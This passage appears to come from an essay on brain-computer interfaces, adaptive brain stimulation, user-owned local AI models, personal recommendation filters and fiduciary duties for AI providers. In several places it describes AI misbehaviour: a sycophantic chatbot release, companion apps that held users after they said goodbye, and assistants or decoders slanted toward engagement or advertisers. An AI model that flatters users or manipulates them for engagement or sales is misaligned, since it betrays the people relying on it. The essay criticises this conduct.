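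At least those instructions are in English, so she could check what the system thought she meant. In her vision of 2030, the assistant takes Conduit's internal representation of her thoughts with no text in between. That would let her communicate a mental image she can't put into words, but it would also remove the easiest place to check for a mistake or a bias. Conduit hasn't built this, and there is no evidence that it or any other company has biased a decoder for money.

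Today's users can usually see what the decoder has produced. Neuralink's engineers have also been working on quicker ways to correct mistakes. Corrections give the user some control over the prior if the company uses them to improve the decoder and doesn't count an uncorrected order as proof that the user was happy with it.

### How closed-loop stimulation works

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) sends electrical pulses through electrodes implanted deep in the brain. Doctors use it to treat Parkinson's disease, often with constant stimulation. Adaptive DBS is a closed loop, meaning the device measures brain activity and changes the stimulation in response.

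The signal is usually the strength of beta waves, which rise and fall 13 to 30 times a second, in a small brain region called the subthalamic nucleus. Strong beta waves tend to accompany the slowness and stiffness of Parkinson's. *Controlling Parkinson's Disease With Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation* (Little, Pogosyan and colleagues, 2014) describes an early system that used this signal. The equipment filtered the recording around each patient's beta peak and smoothed it into a running measure of strength. When that measure crossed a threshold, the stimulator ramped up over a quarter of a second to a voltage that the researchers already knew would help.

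Medtronic's newer system can use one threshold or two. A simple rule with two thresholds looks like this:

$$u_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \min(u_t + r,\; u_{\max}) & \text{if } b_t > b_{\text{high}} \\ \max(u_t - r,\; u_{\min}) & \text{if } b_t < b_{\text{low}} \\ u_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *b* is the strength of the beta waves, *u* is the stimulation and *r* is the size of each adjustment. Say the thresholds are 20 and 30, in arbitrary units, and the current can vary between 2 and 3 milliamps in steps of 0.1. As a patient's morning pill wears off, the beta reading climbs to 34 and the current rises from 2.4 to 2.5, then to 2.6, until the reading drops below 30. After the next pill, the reading falls to 17 and the current comes down again.

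Clinicians program these settings. *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*, which describes the methods of the main clinical trial, reports that when the device uses two thresholds, the clinician can also choose how long a change must last before the device responds, between 1.2 and 2 seconds. The device doesn't learn new rules itself. If the patient feels worse, the clinician changes the rule, usually at an office visit.

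The MIT essay calls reinforcement learning one of the dominant approaches to adaptive stimulation, but the trial's methods don't fit that description. The difference matters for control because a device with fixed thresholds resembles the machine in the cursor game that followed a predictable rule, while a device that kept adjusting its own rule to improve a score could behave more like the one that steered. The essay warns that such a controller might gradually drift from the behaviour that regulators tested. It adds that, as a safeguard, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to specify which parts of a learning algorithm may update without a new authorisation.

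The FDA approved Medtronic's system in February 2025. According to Healio's *FDA approves first adaptive deep brain stimulation system for Parkinson's disease* (2025), the trial included 68 people who were already receiving DBS. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* reports clinically meaningful benefits, but patients in those comparisons knew which kind of stimulation they were getting, so their expectations may have contributed. Medtronic described the trial as randomised, according to Healio, but the title of the published results describes it as nonrandomised.

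A smaller study in the same proceedings shows that a patient's results can depend on which symptoms the clinician decides to treat. When researchers stimulated at 140 pulses a second, patients who tended to freeze in mid-step walked better, and their other symptoms improved too. At 60 pulses a second, their walking still improved, but their slowness and tremor were no better than with the stimulator off. Someone who judged the device only by its effect on walking could have chosen either setting, but a patient who also wanted steadier hands would have good reason to prefer the higher one.

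### Stimulation, mood and reward

Stimulation can also affect how people feel. The MIT essay lists mood changes among the side effects of constant stimulation, but doesn't say how many patients have them. It also warns that a closed-loop device could destabilise someone's mood if it misread their brain activity. Researchers are trying to use stimulation's effect on mood to treat depression, with adaptive stimulators that act on mood-related circuits.

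The essay also claims that "no practical obstacles" separate this kind of treatment from nudging people's decisions. That seems too strong, since the same essay describes closed-loop treatment for depression as promising, which is some way short of routine. A beta-wave sensor detects a movement problem, so a company that wanted to control mood would first need an equally dependable signal for mood. It would also need customers willing to have the surgery.

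Changing someone's mood is also different from changing what they want. A treatment that lifts a person's depression might make them keener to use an app, or give them the energy to delete it. To sell more of one product, the owner would have to make the stimulation depend on what the person was doing, so that they came to associate the reward with that product.

In the earlier example of the prediction-error model, a phone's chime came to predict a message worth 10 units, so a dull message worth 2 was a disappointment. Suppose an implant added stimulation that the brain treated as another 8 units whenever the dull message arrived. Under the model, the person would learn to expect 2 + 8 = 10 units, and the dull message would become as attractive as the good one. To keep people using it, an app currently has to offer something they find interesting, funny or at least annoying. If the implant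 supplied the reward, the app could keep them without offering any of those things.

Robinson and Berridge argue that wanting can grow without liking. If so, people might not even enjoy the reward. But this is conjecture. The Parkinson's devices stimulate the brain in response to signs of a movement disorder, and the trials provide no evidence of a company using rewards from an implant to sell anything.

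Healthy people might also have good reasons to want stimulation. Bashkansky hopes it will make her brain as adaptable as it was when she was 18. Others might want to dull a craving for sugar. The technology for helping someone resist a craving could be very similar to the technology for creating one, so the difference would be who chose the target and who could change it later.

### What it costs to give up an implant

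Surgery is the most obvious burden of an implant, but the person has already been through it by the time they think about leaving. It discourages them from leaving if switching to a rival would mean a second operation. For many patients, losing the abilities the implant gives them would be a stronger deterrent.

Before his Neuralink implant in 2024, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, controlled a computer with a stick in his mouth. Vance, who profiled him for LIFE, writes that Arbaugh felt for years that he was only a burden on his family. The implant made it easier for him to text, shop and play chess. Tesla Mag reports that Arbaugh has since gone back to studying, and that another participant, a medical student, uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day. These benefits are large, and each man would lose them without the device.

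The cursor game shows how a player's alternatives affect their bargaining power. A player with a slightly better task to switch to could have limited the machine's steering, but one whose only alternative was the machine that never moved would have stayed even at the machine's optimum. Similarly, the people with the most to gain from an implant are in the weakest position to object if its owner later changes the terms.

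Calibration, or fitting the decoder to a particular brain, adds a smaller burden. Brain signals drift, so the software needs regular adjustment. Neuralink trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of participants' recordings, which cut calibration for some users from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week. This makes the implant easier to live with, but it could also make switching to a rival's harder, because the rival would not have the recordings. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that the first participant alone supplied more than 9,000 hours of the recordings.

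But the same research could make switching easier. In one test, Neuralink moved a model from one participant to another, leaving 99% of it unchanged, and it still outperformed the second participant's existing decoder. If most of what a decoder learns applies to everyone, a rival with plenty of data could quickly adapt its decoder to a new customer. Switching would still be difficult if the rival's software couldn't read the electrodes already in the customer's head.

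Users also depend on the company for maintenance. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports Musk's estimate that only about 400 of the 1,024 electrodes in the second recipient were providing signals. The first recipient had lost even more after threads pulled back from his brain. Neuralink says that it has since fixed the problem and that signals improved in 18 of the next 20 participants. But users can't take an implant to a repair shop, and they would be in serious trouble if the manufacturer stopped supporting it.

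A headband requires no surgery, but people might still come to rely on it. Bashkansky predicts that by 2030 she will find it annoying to talk to an AI without one. That is only a forecast from somebody building the product, and people also find it annoying to go without their glasses. But it suggests that makers of removable devices also expect customers to become reluctant to remove them.

### Why AI companies want to build the interface

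Neuralink is the furthest along of the companies that talk about merging. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company announced in November 2026 that the FDA had let it begin a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. More than 30 people had taken part in its trials by then. The implant is still experimental, and the announcement invited people with ALS, a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells that control muscles, to take part.

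Neuralink's plans go beyond medicine. InfoCity's *Neuralink планирует провести испытания быстрого перевода мыслей человека в текст* (2025) reports that Neuralink's president, D.J. Seo, hopes to put an implant in a healthy person by 2030. People could then send questions to a language model by thinking them, and hear the answers through wireless earphones. Neuralink has already tried part of this with a man who has ALS. He imagines saying "Hey Neuralink" and then a task, which is carried out on his computer by an agent based on Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI. Engineers built the prototype during a 72-hour visit to his home.

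Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, is developing a less invasive interface. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) describes plans to use ultrasound, and molecules in place of electrodes, so that nothing has to go into brain tissue. It also cites Bloomberg's figure of $252 million for the company's first funding round, in January 2026. OpenAI took part, but The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup* notes that the size of its stake is unknown. Infobae reports that Merge Labs hasn't said what medical or commercial products it will offer.

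*Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives OpenAI's reasons for the investment. OpenAI expects brain interfaces to give anyone a natural way to interact with AI, and it plans to work with Merge Labs on AI models for the research. It describes Merge Labs' mission as increasing people's ability, agency and experience. It also says that these interfaces will benefit from AI that can "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals. This accurately describes the engineering problem, but a small bias in how the AI interprets intent is hard for the user to detect, as the coffee example showed.

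An AI provider has several reasons to own the brain interface. Most people now reach a chatbot through a phone or computer that another company made, and they can open a rival's app on the same device. A company that controlled the interface could have its own assistant answer when a person thinks of a question. It could also collect brain recordings that its competitors couldn't get. Some of the motive may be technical, since a decoder and an assistant probably work better when the same engineers can adjust both.

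Data is especially valuable because progress seems to depend on large amounts of it. Bashkansky reports that Conduit's predictions improve linearly with the logarithm of the hours recorded. If going from 1,000 to 10,000 hours improves the predictions by a certain amount, the next improvement of the same size would take another 90,000 hours. The company hasn't published enough for outsiders to check this. If the claim is right, a firm with many daily users would have a large advantage, and giving away headbands might be a cheap way to get them.

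Other firms have similar plans. Fierce Biotech's *Synchron and Nvidia set sights on AI model* describes a project to train an AI model directly on recordings from Synchron's implants. Gestala, a Chinese startup that raised about $84 million in its first six months, aims eventually to read from and write to the whole brain with ultrasound, according to its own press release, *China's BCI Race Accelerates* (2026). Its first product is still in development.

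None of this contradicts the companies' stated aim of giving people more agency. A company can sincerely want that and also profit from it, but its plans can change, as OpenAI's did when it turned to advertising.

### What the interface adds beyond the phone

A sceptic could accept everything above and still think brain interfaces are the wrong thing to worry about. Today's commercially developed implants mostly read the motor cortex, they go to people with serious disabilities, and medical regulators supervise them. Phones have billions of users and very little of that supervision. Every chatbot experiment in the previous sections used ordinary text, and the companion apps that tried to keep users talking after they said goodbye did so without an implant.

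The sceptic is largely right about the patients. A man who can order his own coffee and phone his wife has more control over his day than before, whatever the company's long-term plans. Trial participants also have unusual influence over the product and teach the company a good deal. Tesla Mag reports that Neuralink has admitted none of the engineers who write its speech software has an implant, so they can't feel whether a design is any good and have to ask participants. With about 30 people taking part, one person's complaint can lead to a software change within hours.

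That influence will shrink if the number of users grows from 30 to 30 million. The medical supervision may also cover less than it seems to. A regulator can test whether an implant is safe and whether the decoder works, but once the implant sends a command to Grok, the user is using a general-purpose chatbot whose owner can retrain it for commercial reasons. The implant could pass every test while the chatbot became more sycophantic or began to favour particular shops. Phone users face the same problem, but the patient has fewer other ways to get things done.

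Brain interfaces add almost nothing to companies' influence over healthy people in 2026, because hardly any healthy people have one. What they might add later depends on which of the phone's inconveniences they remove. In International Business Times' *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface*, the futurist Ray Kurzweil says he wants to "merge the smartphone with the brain" and describes the phone as a barrier that slows people's access to AI. He has a point, since typing a long question on a small screen is slow.

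Some of the delay between wanting something and buying it is useful. A woman who thinks about buying boots has to pick up her phone, find the shop and press a button, and at any of those steps she may decide that her old boots are fine. An assistant that acted on her first thought through a brain interface might buy boots she would have decided against ten seconds later. Her purchases would rise, and a company that measured success by purchases would conclude that the interface was better than the phone at giving her what she wanted.

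A well-designed interface could restore the delay by requiring her to confirm anything that costs money. It could also help her keep to a budget. Whether it does would depend on the owner's objective, and the owner would lose some sales by adding confirmations.

The protections around today's implants may not carry over to such a product. Bridge Neurotech, another startup that Infobae describes, is working on a wearable ultrasound device because so few people want brain surgery. Its founder points out that implant makers must meet a very high standard of safety and benefit because surgery is risky. A headband that someone can buy for work and take off at night avoids the risks of surgery, so its maker may have to show much less before selling it.

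## Models that the user owns

The simplest reply to the objection is that people should own the AI models they merge with. If nobody else can set a model's objective, no company can use the model to train its owner. In the cursor game, a participant who could choose the machine's slope would have reduced their own cost to zero, and ownership is meant to give people that choice.

A person can own only some parts of an AI system. The weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and they determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy can keep using the model after its developer has replaced it. Whoever runs the computing hardware can switch the model off or swap it for another. The system's memory holds information about the person, such as past conversations and preferences. The reward for further training is the score that decides which replies become more likely, so controlling it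 comes closest to controlling the objective. A person also needs the right to refuse updates, because an update can suddenly change everything else. ChatGPT's users had no such right when OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

### Who could change the objective tomorrow

| Arrangement | What the user controls | Who could change the objective without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted assistant | Some settings, and whether to leave | The provider |
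| Hosted assistant with portable memory | The same, plus a copy of their personal data | The provider |
| Open-weight model on rented servers | Which model to use, and often its instructions | The company that runs the servers |
| Local model tuned by its user | Weights, hardware, memory, reward and updates | Nobody, unless the device or its software accepts outside changes |

Portable memory doesn't stop a provider from changing the objective, but it makes leaving easier. *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization* (Liu and Wang, 2026) calls for user profiles that people can inspect, correct and carry between services. But a portable profile also gives each new provider a ready-made model of the person, which could make them easier to steer. So people would need to decide which parts of the profile each service receives.

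Open weights are model parameters that a developer has published for anyone to download. Few people own a computer that can run the largest of these models, so many rent one. Starry Hope's *When to Use Ollama Cloud vs Local AI in 2026* (2026) describes one such service, Ollama Cloud, which retired a DeepSeek model on 27 August and changed its pricing four days later. A customer who preferred the old model could take the published weights to another host, which isn't possible when OpenAI withdraws a model it has never published. But a host could also add hidden instructions or substitute a different model, and customers might not notice, though there is no sign that Ollama does this.

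Secure hardware could make such tampering harder. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research laboratory, describes a prototype in which the user's device and the server agree on temporary encryption keys, and the server's processors isolate the model from everything else on the machine. This protects the privacy of the conversation and the integrity of the software, but the host could still stop offering the model.

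With a local model, the user decides whether anything changes, provided that the software doesn't update itself and the device's firmware is trustworthy. The user must also keep intruders out, because somebody who broke into a personal AI system could set its objective as easily as a company could. *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026) warns readers not to copy the tools it describes and assume they are secure.

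### Running and tuning a model at home

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Buying an Affordable Personal Computer for Running Modern AI Models*, ephektikoi explains that the computer reads the whole model from memory for each token. The model therefore has to fit in memory, and the memory's speed limits how quickly the model can write.

Quantisation makes a model smaller by storing each weight with fewer bits. The approximate size is

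$$\text{gigabytes} = \frac{\text{billions of weights} \times \text{bits per weight}}{8}$$

A model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 13.5 at four bits. The download for one such model, Qwen3.5 27B, is 17 gigabytes, probably because some of its weights are stored at more than four bits. Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple’s Mac Studio* gives memory speeds of 1,200 gigabytes a second for Apple's Mac Studio and 273 for a Dell computer built around Nvidia's GB10 chip. Dividing these speeds by the 17-gigabyte download size gives ceilings of about 70 and 16 tokens a second.

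Some newer models use only part of their weights for each token, which makes them much faster for their size. *ローカルLLMは本当に手元で動くのか？*, a Japanese guide to local models (一色, 2026), gives the example of a version of Google's Gemma 4 that uses about 4 billion of its 26 billion weights at a time. 一色 found Gemma 4 good enough for translation on a graphics card with just 8 gigabytes of memory, but still recommends hosted models for demanding programming work.

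The download sizes and memory limits that Starry Hope lists show what different machines can hold:

| Computer's memory | A model that fits | Download size |
|---|---|---|
| 16 GB | Qwen3.5 9B | 6.6 GB |
| 32 GB | Qwen3.5 27B | 17 GB |
| 128 GB | Qwen3.5 122B | 81 GB |
| 256 GB | GLM-5.3-Flash, with 320 billion weights | About 160 GB |
| 512 GB | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Not given |

Two of the largest open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, don't fit on any Mac Studio.

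Computers that can run models locally vary widely in price. According to ephektikoi, a used computer that quickly runs models with 8 to 14 billion weights costs around 1,000 Canadian dollars. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia says 'local AI is here'* puts Nvidia's DGX Spark, which has 128 gigabytes of memory, at $4,699. Tom's Hardware reports that the nearly identical Dell it tested now costs $10,000, and the Mac Studio it tested costs at least $12,300. ChatGPT Plus costs $240 a year, so even the $4,699 machine would take more than 19 years to pay for itself, before electricity. Tom's Guide concedes that hosted models are significantly more capable. Few people would buy such a machine to save money, unless they would otherwise pay for very heavy use. Renting an open model is much cheaper than buying a machine. Ollama's Pro plan costs $20 a month, the same as ChatGPT Plus.

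To tune a model, a user collects examples of replies they want, or pairs of replies with the better one marked, and trains the model to produce more like them. A common shortcut, low-rank adaptation, leaves each original table of weights *W* alone and learns a small correction:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains almost 17 million numbers. *B* could have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and *A* could have 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. This is why a home computer can tune a model that only a large data centre could have trained from scratch. *NVIDIA vs. AMD vs. Apple* (Vijey, 2026) recommends local machines for tuning smaller models and rented ones for large training runs.

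The user can also restore the original model by deleting the correction, so they can compare the two versions and see what the new objective changed. A company's customers usually can't make this comparison.

In its guide for developers, NVIDIA suggests testing a model on examples from one's own work, and having another language model grade the results when there are too many for people to check. This saves time, but if the grader is a commercial model and the user always keeps the version it scores highest, an outside company has some influence over what the user's model is optimized to do.

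### How far behind the open models are

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January. The average difference on its capabilities index was 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Later results for particular skills show a wider gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly (published in September) and six to seven months in cyber capabilities (published in October). These tests are narrower than the May index, so they don't show that open models are falling further behind overall.

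The lag in months can also make the gap seem smaller than it is. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculates that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a score a closed model had reached 3.4 months earlier. That score was 51, but the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. Someone using GLM-5.2 to compete with users of the newest closed model has to make up those nine points, even though 51 was recently the best score available.

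Models that fit on a personal device are even further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to do well on particular tests.

Epoch's May 2026 scores provide a rough update. Epoch lists Qwen 3.5 Flash as a hosted model with 35 billion weights, a size that would fit on a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory after quantisation. It came out in February 2026 and scored 144.9. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scored 147.3, so the small model was about ten months behind. Kimi K2.5, a much larger open model from January 2026, scored 148.2. Ten months is only an approximation, because the uncertainty ranges for these scores overlap and a hosted model may differ from the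 version people can download.

Many everyday tasks don't require the newest model. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) found that local models matched or beat leading hosted models on 71.3% of single-turn queries (one question and one answer), up from 23.2% in 2023. The tasks that advocates of merging have in mind would be longer and more varied, so this figure probably overstates how well local models would handle them. In *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk promoting local AI, Osman (2026) predicts that a model running on one high-end gaming card will match GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months.

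### A personal filter for commercial systems

Someone who can't own a commercial system could still own an AI agent that filters what the system shows them. *InstructAgent* (Xu, 2025) proposes an agent that protects a user by standing between them and a recommender. The agent interprets the user's instructions, learns from their feedback and ranks items accordingly. On four datasets, it improved standard measures of ranking quality by an average of 16.6% over the best existing methods.

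Reordering a platform's recommendations can't add anything the platform left out, so *AgentRecommender* (Sato, 2026) lets the agent explore beyond them. If a shopper wants to see both cheap and expensive kettles, the agent picks a promising item from the platform's list, opens its page in the background and collects the recommendations there. After up to eight of these steps, it chooses ten items from everything it found.

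Sato tested this on records of films, music and shopping, using a standard algorithm to stand in for the platform. The share of home-product lists with five cheap and five expensive items rose from 16% to 64%, and the share of film lists split equally between older and newer titles rose from 0% to 68%. An agent that only reordered the platform's ten items necessarily scored the same as the platform, because Sato's measures ignored order.

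These results show that the agent can find what it is told to find, but not whether people were better off, because no real users took part. The simulated platform also didn't block the extra requests, as a real one might. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, a hosted model, so the model's provider could have changed how the filter behaved. *Alexandria* (2025) has a similar weakness, because its users also don't own the model it relies on. Its browser extension re-ranks posts on X according to values that the user selects, but sends each post to the researchers' server, where the hosted model GPT-4o-mini labels it.

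There is better evidence that people can choose a different objective for their feeds. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) re-ranked participants' own X feeds by values such as caring, achievement and novelty, in two experiments with 141 and 250 people. The weights came from a questionnaire in one experiment and from controls that participants set themselves in the other. Participants could tell the new rankings from X's usual one without labels, though this became harder when they combined many values.

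When 188 X feeds were re-ranked by what people said they valued, the new order was, on average, almost unrelated to X's. The average Kendall's tau between the two orders was 0.06, on a scale where 1 means identical, 0 means unrelated and −1 means reversed. At that value, only about 53% of pairs of posts appear in the same order in both rankings.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, to test how changing a feed's ranking affects people. They used a browser extension to alter Facebook, X and Reddit feeds over six months around the 2024 US presidential election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' usual rankings or to one of five alternatives, which favoured content such as constructive posts or reliable news.

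On average, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between political camps by 0.027 standard deviations. One part of the index, the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other, fell by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but about 19 seconds a day longer on X. They reported slightly worse experiences, and Stray and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing.

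By our test, the ranking objective had a little influence. The true effect may be larger, since the extension didn't work on phones. Still, the filters did little to improve these people's lives. The researchers chose the filters' objectives, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would benefit more from filters that followed their own.

### What the developer leaves in the weights

A downloaded model keeps the training its developer gave it. Open weights need not include the training data or a full account of the methods, according to 一色's guide. If the developer rewarded flattery, the copy will flatter its new owner too. Refusing updates can therefore preserve bad training as well as good training.

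The best reply is that the owner can change the weights and the developer can't change them back. A user who found a companion too clingy could reduce its warmth, as Kirk and colleagues did with Llama, but ChatGPT's customers have no access to the model's internals. Publishing the weights also helps auditors, who can study the exact model people use, whereas a hosted model may have changed by the time an audit appears.

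Even so, the user may not find the problem or fix it, especially if the model misbehaves only with a few vulnerable people, as Williams and Carroll's did. Someone with little technical knowledge may do better by comparing answers from several developers' models, because a slant that all of them share is less likely to come from one company's commercial aims. But comparing models can't reveal a flaw they all share, such as a tendency to flatter.

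### Training on clicks or on considered judgements

Users could also bring the engagement objective back themselves, for example by training an assistant on whatever keeps them typing. By our test no company controls these users, since no company's objective is involved, but the assistant can still exploit their drives as a companion app might.

Training a model for engagement can be reasonable. Someone learning Spanish may want an assistant that keeps the conversation going for another half hour. The danger is that clicks are easy to collect, so a user may train the model on them without deciding that they want more of what they click on.

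A better approach is to train on considered judgements, such as a rating the next morning. Take the earlier example of the woman who wants more sleep. At eleven at night, her assistant can either wrap up the conversation or raise a new topic. Wrapping up scores 0.4 for immediate engagement and 0.9 in her ratings the next morning, while a new topic scores 0.9 and 0.2. If the morning ratings have a weight of *q* and engagement has the rest, the totals are

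$$\text{wrap up} = 0.4 + 0.5q \qquad\qquad \text{new topic} = 0.9 - 0.7q$$

Her assistant will wrap up and let her go to bed only if *q*, the weight on her morning ratings, is above about 0.42. But if she produces 60 clicks a day and three morning ratings, counting every signal equally gives the ratings a weight of less than 0.05. Each rating has to count about 15 times as much as a click for *q* to pass the threshold.

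Considered judgements take effort, and people may not keep making them. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets people describe the feed they want in plain language. A language model turns the description into sources and selection rules, which the user can edit. Fifteen users of the social network Bluesky tried the tool over several weeks and found that it helped them discover useful posts and avoid unwanted ones. It also took more work than they were used to, and some struggled with it. In their comments, they favoured a mixture of deliberate choices and engagement-based recommendations.

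That was a small study of people willing to try a new tool, so the effort might put off even more of the general public. To reduce the effort, a local assistant could ask for very few ratings, perhaps three a week, and give them a large weight. It could also ask the user to write down their goals before training begins, so they can check later whether their standards have shifted. This wouldn't settle which of the two sets of wants is right, but the user would at least find out that they differ.

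### The pull of stronger systems

Even people who would prefer to own their AI may feel pressure to use a hosted one. If a lawyer's rivals all use a hosted model that is ten months ahead of the one she owns, she may lose clients by sticking to hers. Musk's case for merging adds to this pressure, because he wants people to merge so that they can keep up with the most capable machines. Someone who merges for that reason can't be content with an AI that was among the best last year.

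For some work, open models are already good enough. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the same programming and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's growth (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*). Those models are too big to run in most homes, but people can rent them. A model that translates a letter well is also still just as useful for that after a better one appears. The pressure to switch to a better model is strongest in contests, such as lawsuits or trading, where people need to be ahead of somebody else.

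People also depend on developers to keep publishing their best models. Alibaba has released many open models, but Epoch lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through the company's servers. Nobody can withdraw a model that a user has already downloaded, but it would gradually become obsolete if companies stopped publishing new ones.

The most promising compromise is to keep the person's memory and objective on their own machine and use a stronger hosted system for difficult tasks. Tom's Guide describes Perplexity's Portable Computer, a package of local AI software that starts every task on the user's machine. If the local model can't complete a step, the software asks for permission before sending that step to the cloud. The lawyer could have a hosted model check a point of law without giving it her diary, her moods or ten years of conversations.

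This greatly reduces what the provider can learn about her, and it keeps the provider's objective out of the system that has the most information about her. But the hosted model could still slant its answer, and by the fortieth permission request of the day, she may approve it without reading it. In both cases, she would still depend on whatever loyalty the law requires of the provider.

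## Fiduciary duties and legal limits on AI and neural data

The law currently requires little loyalty from chatbot providers. Lawyers owe their clients a *fiduciary duty*, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully in another person's interest. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) notes that this duty doesn't yet extend to conversational AI and proposes holding chatbots to a similar standard. If a user's interests conflict with an advertiser's, the chatbot could favour the advertiser without telling the user.

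### What a fiduciary owes

Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, trace fiduciary duties back to Hammurabi's Code. Today these duties bind trustees, lawyers, doctors, investment advisers and company directors. The details vary by profession and country, but three duties matter most here. *Loyalty* means putting the client's interests ahead of one's own. *Care* means acting competently and learning the relevant facts before deciding. *Confidentiality* means not exploiting or passing on what the client has revealed.

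Legal scholars justify these duties in two ways. Some point to dependence. A patient can't check a surgeon's judgement, and has to reveal private facts and hand over control of their body to get help. The surgeon could easily abuse that position, so the law demands more of surgeons than of furniture sellers.

Others start from the limits of contracts. Clients hire lawyers because they lack legal knowledge, so they can't write a contract that covers everything a lawyer should do in every situation. The duties of loyalty and care fill the gaps with the terms the two would probably have agreed to if they could have negotiated every detail. On this view, a fiduciary can charge more, because loyalty means giving up some chances to profit.

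Both arguments apply to an AI layer. The user can't inspect how it was trained, and no contract could specify what a brain decoder should do with every ambiguous signal.

A fiduciary can also break the duty of loyalty without hurting anyone. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, gives the example of a trustee who invests a trust's money in a venture from which she personally profits. She is in breach even if the venture succeeds, because her interest has compromised her judgement. Applying this rule to AI would help users, who would struggle to prove harm from a slight bias spread over thousands of conversations.

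### Information fiduciaries and their critics

The legal scholar Jack Balkin wants to extend these duties to companies that collect personal data. In *Fixing Social Media's Grand Bargain*, an essay for the Hoover Institution, he calls such companies "information fiduciaries" because they know a great deal about their users, who know little about them but have to trust them. He would require the companies, and anyone who receives the data from them, to accept duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty.

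Balkin applies these duties to the Cambridge Analytica scandal. A researcher used a personality quiz on Facebook to collect data on about 300,000 people who took it and an estimated 87 million of their friends. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica used the data to build psychological profiles. In Balkin's view, Facebook would have broken all three duties, because it failed to vet its partners, let them have the data without holding them to equivalent obligations, and allowed them to manipulate its users for profit.

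But Balkin would hold Facebook to a lower standard than a doctor. His duty of loyalty mainly forbids companies to act like con artists, who win people's trust and then betray it. He would still allow targeted advertising, although he admits it creates "a perpetual conflict of interest" between the company and its users.

Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, attack the proposal largely because of that concession. They argue that Facebook's directors already owe duties to shareholders, that what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders, and that the company has little reason to put users first as long as only advertisers pay. They also point out that most users don't understand how Facebook classifies them, whereas a traditional fiduciary's client understands and approves the main terms of the relationship. They summarise their case in *Symposium*,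 a post introducing a debate about the paper.

More broadly, they fear that the fiduciary label would make the business model look respectable. A company could give up a few outrageous practices, call itself trustworthy and carry on collecting data. Lawmakers might then lose interest in breaking up dominant firms or restricting how they make money.

Balkin replies that duties to users are compatible with duties to shareholders. Directors must pursue profit within the law, so a new legal duty would only narrow how they may do it. He also expects the duty to change business models. He presents it as an addition to competition law, and would require companies to work with rival applications and let regulators inspect their algorithms. LPE Project's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* argues that corporate law would push directors to respect users' interests, and that comparable duties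 already work in financial services.

Balkin has the stronger legal argument about shareholders. A minimum wage also reduces profits, but directors don't betray shareholders by paying it. However, a company that earns more from disloyal conduct will still look for the most profitable conduct the law allows, and a duty that only rules out con artistry leaves much disloyal conduct legal.

Khan and Pozen also object that doctors and lawyers use their expertise to give individual advice, while Facebook mainly provides access to a network. This objection is weaker against AI assistants. A chatbot that helps someone choose a treatment or contest a parking fine gives individual advice, and may need private information to do it well. In that respect it resembles the traditional professions more closely than the platforms Balkin had in mind do.

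Legal scholars have developed the information fiduciary proposal further than courts or legislatures have. When Khan and Pozen's draft appeared in 2019, no court had recognised an information fiduciary under the common law, according to LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties*. Several bills in Congress and state legislatures have included duties of loyalty, but *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty* describes national regulation in the United States as unlikely in the near term. The European Union went further with its Data Governance Act of 2022, which says that services that arrange data sharing between individuals and companies should owe the individuals a fiduciary duty, though this does not cover every AI provider.

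### From loyal data handling to loyal AI

A company could protect a person's data perfectly and still train an assistant to exploit that person. Later proposals therefore cover how systems behave as well as what happens to the data.

In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, Richards and Hartzog (2022) propose forbidding companies to design digital tools or process data in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. The duty would arise when a company invites trust, controls what the person experiences online, and the person becomes vulnerable by relying on it. It would extend only as far as that reliance, so a company that runs someone's calendar wouldn't have to look after their marriage, but it couldn't use the calendar to work out when they were too tired to resist a sales pitch.

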